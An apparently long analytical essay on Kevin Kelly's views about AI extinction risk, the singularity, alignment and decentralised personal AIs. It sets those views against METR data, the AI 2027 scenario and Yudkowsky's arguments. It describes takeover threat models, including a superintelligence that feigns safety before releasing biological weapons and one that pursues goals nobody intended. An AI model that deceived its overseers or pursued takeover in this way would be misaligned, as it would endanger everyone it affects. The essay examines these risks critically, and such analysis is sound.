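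It is less clear how much these agents can do outside a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task-length estimates based on METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Newsroom America reports that models were weaker on tasks that call for judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

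This gives Kelly's view some support. An agent that succeeds half the time at each step has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing ten steps, unless it can notice its failures and try again. Killing everyone is also not a task with a known solution that an AI can check its work against. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so a long time horizon does not show that an AI can grow a virus or run a factory.

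However, a dangerous AI might not have to hurry. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker quotes the scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write. In the scenario, a superintelligent AI first appears to be safe, and the world gets cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. The AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and it releases biological weapons only in mid-2030. By then it has had plenty of time for experiments, and people have been glad of the results. Pinker is right that this is a long chain of guesses. But the thinkism objection does not apply to it, because the AI in the story has factories and does not rely on thought alone.

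### Whether the will to survive is enough

The best evidence for Kelly's other reason is that predators fail in many of their hunts. A common explanation is that the prey has more to lose, since it would die if caught and the predator would only miss a meal if it failed.

That explains why a particular rabbit gets away, but a species can win most of its chases and still die out if deaths outnumber births for long enough. Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, presumably wanted to live as much as any rabbit does. Caring more than the hunters did made no difference, because the hunters had boats and harpoons. Europeans first described the species in 1741, and hunters had killed the last one within about thirty years.

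They wanted meat and did not intend to wipe out the species. The dodo is an even clearer case of unintended extinction, because sailors brought rats and pigs that ate its eggs, and settlers cut down its forest. Kelly's contest between the will to kill and the will to survive leaves out unintended extinction, which is the kind that worries many AI researchers most. In *AI 2027*, the AI has nothing against people, but they are "too much of an impediment".

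Gowers used to have a related doubt, and in January 2025 he told Yudkowsky that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone, and that it was unclear whether AI had any. He now counts this among the objections that come to mind first and already have well-known answers. A chess program may want nothing, but it will still take your queen if that helps it win.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the case at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a shorter statement that they helped to write, argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that these would very probably be the wrong ones, and that building it would then be lethal. They define superintelligence as AI that far surpasses humans in economic, scientific and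 military ability. If they are right, both of Kelly's reasons fail, because such a machine would be good at making things happen as well as at thinking, and human determination would make almost no difference.

They have strong evidence that AI can exceed human ability. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professional to never losing to the best. But Go also shows why Kelly's point about experiments matters. A program can learn Go by playing millions of games against itself because a simulated game of Go is a real game, whereas a simulated epidemic leaves out much of what happens in a real one. Go therefore supports the claim that machines can far surpass people, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly they could do so in a laboratory or a war.

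People also have advantages that sea cows lacked. They live on every continent, they can notice a threat and organise against it, and some of them are in bunkers or submarines. In *AI 2027*, drones have to find the last few survivors. Killing everyone must be far harder than killing most people, so Kelly's argument does lower the odds, but only of complete extinction. A disaster that killed one person in ten would still mean 800 million deaths, and the survivors' will to live would not have prevented it.

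### "Just more code"

Kelly considered AI alignment a worthy aim, but in 2023 he thought the technical side was easy. He told Noahpinion that it was not difficult to put ethical guidelines into an AI because "it is just more code". He thought the hard part was that people want AIs to behave better than humans do but cannot agree on what "better" means.

The disagreement Kelly described is real. An AI that gives advice on abortion or religion cannot please everybody, so somebody has to choose how it will answer. Kelly thought that AIs had exposed how "shallow and inconsistent" human ethics are, and he called making AIs better than people "a huge project".

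He was wrong about the code. Programmers train a very large network on text and then on examples and ratings of good behaviour, rather than writing a chatbot's values line by line. The training adjusts billions of numbers whose individual meaning nobody knows. A company can write a rule in an afternoon and train the model on it, but it can't read through those numbers to check that the model will follow the rule in a situation nobody thought of.

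Kelly had partly noticed this. In the same answer he said that AIs pick up the prejudices and vices of the average human because they learn from average human work. If a model can pick up bad values that no programmer wrote into it, there is no reason to expect it to adopt good values just because a programmer wrote them.

Extinction is also the case where human disagreement matters least. People argue about what an AI should say on abortion, but almost nobody thinks it should be willing to kill everyone. If alignment were mainly a matter of agreeing on rules, the rule against killing everyone would be the easiest to settle, and Yudkowsky would have little to worry about. He fears that engineers could all agree on that rule, train a superintelligence to follow it, and still get one that doesn't.

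## Reasoning, the singularity and alignment in his writing from 2024 to 2026

In the early 2023 Noahpinion interview where he called ethics "just more code", Kelly also said that the human mind has perhaps a dozen modes of thinking and that engineers had reproduced two of them, perception and pattern matching. He saw no real progress on the others, such as symbolic logic and deductive reasoning. Deduction means working out what must follow from what is already known, as mathematicians do when they prove a theorem.

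Three years later, *Welcome to February 16, 2026* (2026), in the newsletter The Innermost Loop, reported that OpenAI had used its model GPT-5.2 Pro to guess a new formula for how gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, scatter off one another. A version of the model with extra software around it then produced a formal proof of the formula in 12 hours. OpenAI also counted as solved at least six of the ten research-level problems in First Proof, a challenge whose organisers kept the answers confidential so that no model could have seen them.

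Kelly's remark fairly described early 2023, when ChatGPT often failed at simple puzzles. It was a poor guide to later progress because he had pictured each mode of thinking as a separate invention, whereas deduction appeared mostly in larger and better-trained versions of the same kind of network.

### From two modes to three

Kelly has changed his mind about AI reasoning. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far*, a memo he wrote in November 2024 and posted on The Technium in August 2025, he said that some AIs were beginning to think abstractly. In *Three Modes of Cognition* (February 2026), he said that large language models "greatly exceed" humans at what he called knowledge reasoning.

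He gave his explanation in *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, another post on The Technium. He wrote that a grammar book is almost enough to build a sentence, but a paragraph needs logic and an essay needs clear thinking. Human writing therefore contains human thinking, and a program that learns to continue the writing picks up some of the thinking.

That explains how a program can follow an argument when nobody taught it logic, but it explains less well how a program can prove something no human has written down. AI companies now also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce whatever reasoning led to a right answer. Kelly's essay leaves this out, which weakens his suspicion that making language models bigger will bring diminishing returns. The supply of human writing is limited, but a computer can keep generating new practice problems as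 long as someone pays to run it.

In February 2026 Kelly thought AI still lacked continuous learning and a full "world sense", a grasp of how physical objects behave. He thought self-driving cars had some world sense. A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday can avoid it on Tuesday, but a language model stops learning when its training ends, and Kelly argued that this was why AIs could not hold a real job. He exaggerated when he wrote that models get smarter no more than once a year, since OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February. But the lack of continuous learning is a real weakness, because the notes an agent can keep on its mistakes are a poor substitute for practice.

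In the 2024 memo, Kelly also wrote that "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, hype AI more than anyone because they believe in the most extreme version of it. In his view, AI needed exponentially more data and computing for each modest gain in reasoning, so only the inputs were growing exponentially. He concluded that, for policy, "We have time."

The memo repeated his 2017 argument, and when Kelly posted it in August 2025, he added that it still held up. By then METR had published its time horizons, which measure output rather than input and were growing exponentially. Task length does not measure intelligence, as a defender of Kelly could point out, but it does measure what AI can get done. Kelly has better support from the *AI 2027* forecasters, who graded progress in 2025 at nearly 65% of the pace they had predicted, as The Innermost Loop reports. At that rate, what they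 expected to take two years would take about three.

### The singularity that never arrives

Kelly's fullest reply to the idea of runaway AI is *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He wrote it in 2006 and reposted it on The Technium in 2026 because people still thought they were living through a singularity, which he called "an ongoing illusion".

The essay begins with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who borrowed the word "singularity" from the physics of black holes. Vinge imagined computers designing ever smarter computers, faster and faster, until nobody could foresee what came next. Kurzweil put the date at about 2040, in Kelly's account, and hoped that anyone who lived that long could live forever. Kelly pointed out how closely this resembles the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to lift believers into heaven without their dying. In both stories the event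 is coming soon, and people get repaired bodies and keep their minds. The likeness is a good reason to suspect wishful thinking about immortality, but it has no bearing on whether computers can design better computers.

Kelly then asked whether people are clever enough to start such a chain. He described three types of mind:

- A Type 1 mind can imagine another kind of intelligence but cannot make a copy of itself.
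- A Type 2 mind can make artificial minds, but none substantially smarter than itself.
- A Type 3 mind can make one smart enough to build something smarter in its turn.

People assume that they are Type 3, he wrote, but it is only an assumption. A chimp is hundreds of times smarter than an ant and still cannot make a mind smarter than a chimp. (By 2017 he was arguing that nobody can rank animals this way.)

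The question is fair, but it assumes that a single mind builds an AI. Thousands of engineers with computers can do what none of them could do alone, and evolution produced human minds without being a mind. AI has also been used in the work. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, the futurist John Smart cites OpenAI's February 2026 statement that a version of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped to debug its own training. Smart calls this recursive self-improvement, but that overstates it, because people were still running the project.

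Kelly's own assessment has also changed. In May 2026 he updated *Still Out of Control* (2021), a rereading of his 1994 book, and added a sentence saying that people seemed close but had "not yet made an AI that can make itself smarter".

### The mathematics of the curve

Kelly's best-known argument is about charts. On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks almost flat for most of its length and then shoots upwards at the end. If a quantity doubles every year, then wherever the chart stops, the curve was at half its final height one year earlier, a quarter two years earlier and about a thousandth ten years earlier. More generally, if the quantity is e^(kt) and the chart ends at time E, its height at time t as a share of the final height is e^(−k(E−t)), which depends only on the time between t and the end of the chart.

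An exponential chart that ends in 1900 has the same shape as one that ends in 2040, and the steep part is always the last few years. Philip Winston, whose pictures Kelly added to the essay, showed this by extending a chart ten years at a time. With each extension, the part that had looked vertical came to look flat. Kelly is right about this, so the steep end of an exponential chart is not proof that something special is about to happen.

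Other kinds of growth do have a special date. The simplest is C/(T−t), where C is a constant and T is a fixed moment. As t approaches T the bottom of the fraction shrinks to nothing and the whole thing goes to infinity. Here are the two kinds of growth side by side, both starting at 1 and both doubling in the first five years:

| Years from now | Exponential growth | 10/(T−t), with T ten years away |
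|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 8.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 10 | 4 | infinite |

In the right-hand column, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years, and T stays the same however the chart is drawn.

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate is proportional to its size. It grows hyperbolically when the rate is proportional to the square of its size, as it might if AIs that were twice as capable had twice as much to build on and also worked twice as fast. Vinge's loop, in which each generation designs the next one sooner, is closer to hyperbolic growth than to exponential growth, so Kelly's chart argument refutes Kurzweil's version of the singularity but does not apply to Vinge's. Chips or electricity would run short and growth would stop following the formula before T, the time at which it reaches infinity,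 though an AI could have become very powerful by then.

A shrinking doubling time would be the warning sign. METR's estimate has fallen from about seven months to about four, but a single drop is just as consistent with exponential growth at a faster, steady rate.

Kelly also wrote, wrongly, that exponential growth makes a straight line on a "log-log" graph, where each step along either axis multiplies the value by ten. It makes a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic. Near the end of the essay he used the correct term, "linear-log".

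The slip matters because his main exhibit, Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", does have two logarithmic axes. It plots how long ago each major event in history happened against the wait for the next one. A straight line with the slope Kurzweil found means that each wait was a roughly fixed fraction of the time left until the present. Events then arrive at a rate proportional to 1/(T−t), where t is the date and T is today. Kelly treated the line as exponential and inferred that Benjamin Franklin, drawing the same chart in 1800, would have found the singularity arriving that year.

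If the pattern were real, Franklin's chart would not have been straight. If T is the year 2000 and each wait is half the time remaining, events fall in 1000, 1500, 1750 and 1875. Seen from 1800, the waits do not shrink towards zero, and the line levels off. If Franklin's chart would have been straight anyway, as Kelly supposed, the most likely reason is that people in every age list more events from the recent past. That probably explains Kurzweil's chart too, so Kelly was right to distrust it, though not for the reason he gave.

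### Whether anyone would notice

Kelly thought his most important point was that people inside a great transition cannot see it. He used the arrival of language as an example, imagining cavemen around a fire, one of whom excitedly announces that they are talking while the others have no idea what he means. He therefore expected life over the next hundred years to seem ordinary and "certainly not cataclysmic".

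Language probably took many generations to develop, so nobody lived through enough of the change to notice it. People do notice faster changes. Newspaper readers in August 1945, for example, knew that the atomic bomb had changed war. If Kelly is right that a transition is invisible from inside, then we can't conclude that none is under way just because life feels ordinary. But his own method of governing technology, in which people watch for harm and correct it, works only if they can see what is happening.

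A reader called Michael raised a different objection under the 2026 repost. He accepted the argument for smooth exponentials but said that a phase transition is not about speed. Water can cool at a steady rate and still turn to ice at zero degrees. Michael argued that the rules by which things coordinate can also change suddenly while the underlying quantity changes smoothly.

Kelly agreed. He replied that a singularity in the old sense was a phase transition, and that people had confused it with an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster. He said he was "guilty" of the same confusion and that a phase transition could come "any day now".

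This is a large concession, because a transition that could come any day is hard to reconcile with a century of ordinary life or with "We have time". It doesn't refute his arithmetic about exponentials, but that arithmetic was meant to be reassuring, and another reader had just thanked him for easing their existential worries.

### Alignment without a theory

In August 2026 Kelly made a second concession, this time about alignment. Kelly (2026) wrote in *Without a theory of intelligence* that nobody knows what intelligence is, how to measure it, or whether it is one thing or several. He compared AI to the steam engine, which engineers built inefficiently for decades before they understood that its power comes from a difference in temperature and not from heat alone. Once they had the theory, they knew which problems were worth solving. He hoped a theory of intelligence would let a company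 judge whether an approach was any good before spending $100 million on training a model.

He thought there was "a good chance" that real alignment would need such a theory too. Engineers may have to know what a mind's internal workings should look like before they can give it core values as well as rules. He wrote that they are currently doing this by "unscientific trial and error".

Kelly had already told Noahpinion in 2023 that people had "NO IDEA" how their own intelligence works. In *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, a 2025 post on The Technium, he suggested that intelligence is a compound of dozens or hundreds of unknown elements, much as water is a compound of two. He had ChatGPT draw up a table of 49 of them. He expected everyone's theories, including his own, to prove "profoundly wrong".

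Kelly's conclusion about alignment changed. In 2023 he considered putting values into the machine the easy part. In 2026 he thought engineers might not be able to do it properly without a science that does not exist. This is close to the position of the people he disagrees with, although he did not say so and did not mention extinction.

He could have reached that conclusion from his own 1994 book, *Out of Control*. In *Still Out of Control*, Kelly called neural networks "the prime example" of the systems the book describes, in which complex behaviour emerges from many simple parts without central direction. If he is right, nobody can correct a network's behaviour by editing a line of code. Toohey (2026) noted in *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994* that his one big regret about the book is its title, which has "a negative vibe". Kelly says the book is about gaining a new kind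 of power, not about losing control, though the title fits the problem of aligning neural networks rather well.

The steam engine is a mixed precedent. People ran engines usefully for about a century before they had a theory of heat, so AI may also be useful and mostly well behaved without a theory of intelligence. But boilers exploded, often fatally, and engineers could learn by trial and error because each explosion was local. Kelly also allowed that intelligence may be too messy for any general theory. He called that "unfortunate", which understates the problem if real alignment depends on such a theory.

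A few scientists are looking for the theory. Jacob Yates, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, told Kelly about early work that connects learning to the physics of energy. This work might eventually show how much energy and data each unit of learning needs, or how smart anything can get. Kelly expects the search to take patience and does not suggest that companies wait for the result before building stronger systems.

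### Neither heaven nor extinction

None of this has made Kelly more worried about the end of the world. He discussed this with the historian Nils Gilman on the Futurology podcast, and Gilman published his account on 11 September 2026. Kelly said there was "something to" the phrase "the rapture of the nerds", because people talk as if AI must either make everyone immortal or kill everyone. He expects neither, and called himself a protopian. He said paradise would bore him because there would be nothing left to do.

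The account appeared in the week that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years training advanced models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that the industry was "gambling with our lives". In his introduction, Gilman connected the resignation with the conversation. The remarks he quotes from Kelly are about talk of heaven and extinction in general.

Kelly's description fits some enthusiasts, but it is unfair to many people who warn about AI. Gilman himself quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That leaves 75% for everything else, including the mixed future Kelly expects. A person can think protopia is the most likely outcome and still want to plan for a disaster, just as homeowners buy insurance without expecting a fire.

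Gilman took the religious comparison further by drawing on the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who thought that modern movements such as Marxism tried to bring about the end of history by their own efforts. Voegelin's idea may explain why stories of doom and salvation appeal to people in Silicon Valley, but it cannot show that the stories are false. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who publicly backed Coxon, gave a non-religious explanation, saying that competition leads companies to keep building what alarms them.

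### A billion personal AIs

Kelly's recent writing deals more with who will own AI than with whether it will kill people. In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, published on 21 October, Kelly (2026) argued that AI is now probably as centralised as it will ever be. Only a few organisations can afford the data centres. By his figures, however, better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability about every eight months, and with cheaper chips the cost halves every six or seven. Within a few years a model as good as today's best would run on a home device, and within about a decade an individual could afford to train one from scratch.

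The arithmetic works if the trends last. Ten years of such halvings would divide the cost by somewhere between 145,000 and a million, so the $100 million training run he mentioned in August would cost between $100 and $700. If chips stopped improving, it would still cost only about $3,000. But if the cost halved every 16 months, it would cost about $550,000, which few people could pay.

Kelly would much rather have a billion AIs running the world than three or four. He wants an AI as odd as he is, which he has trained on his own life and influences. He also thinks many complaints about AI are really about capitalism. People who owned their AI would gain some independence, because no company could change it overnight or cut them off.

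Home users would still not be equal to the companies, which would have the same improvements. In 2036, a company that still spent $100 million on a training run would get at least 145,000 times as much out of it as someone who spent $700. Kelly admits that the home user would be stuck with the AI of 2026, but thinks this would be good enough for 99% of what most people need. That is plausible for writing letters, but much less so for a lawsuit, a financial market or a war, where success depends on being better than the other side.

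According to Sina's *凯文·凯利：未来五年，99%的AI可能不会直接面对人类* (2026), Kelly also predicted, in a talk in China in September, that within five years 99% of AIs would never interact directly with a human. In 2023 he had put the figure at 90%, without giving a date. Each person would talk to one or two assistants, which would direct hundreds or thousands of hidden agents that negotiate, place orders and pay one another. He thought more money might then pass through the agents' economy than through the human one. He added that such predictions can be wrong, and this one seems at odds with his 2024 view that organisations would need five to ten years just to absorb the AI they already had.

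Kelly has always found the variety of AIs reassuring, because no single machine would run everything. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, who work at Google, start from the same variety in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026) but expect an intelligence explosion. They think societies of agents may together be able to do far more than any one model. The hidden economy of agents also weakens Kelly's favourite form of control, steering AI through use, because people cannot mute or abandon an agent they never encounter.

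He says little about misuse. He wrote that owners would not have to ask permission or train their AI "with certain guidelines", and conceded only that personal AIs would have "tricky trust issues" and create some new problems. But those guidelines include the training that makes a chatbot refuse to help with a biological weapon. If one owner in a million wanted to kill large numbers of people, there would be a thousand such people among a billion owners. Whether they could do it depends on how dangerous an AI of today's quality turns out to be, and on whether defenders with newer models could stay ahead. That would be harder against a biological attack, because a vaccine takes months, while a software patch can go out in hours.

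Wide ownership would also make mistakes harder to undo. Governments were able to redirect the use of DDT because they could find the people who made and sprayed it, but nobody could recall a model from a billion private devices.
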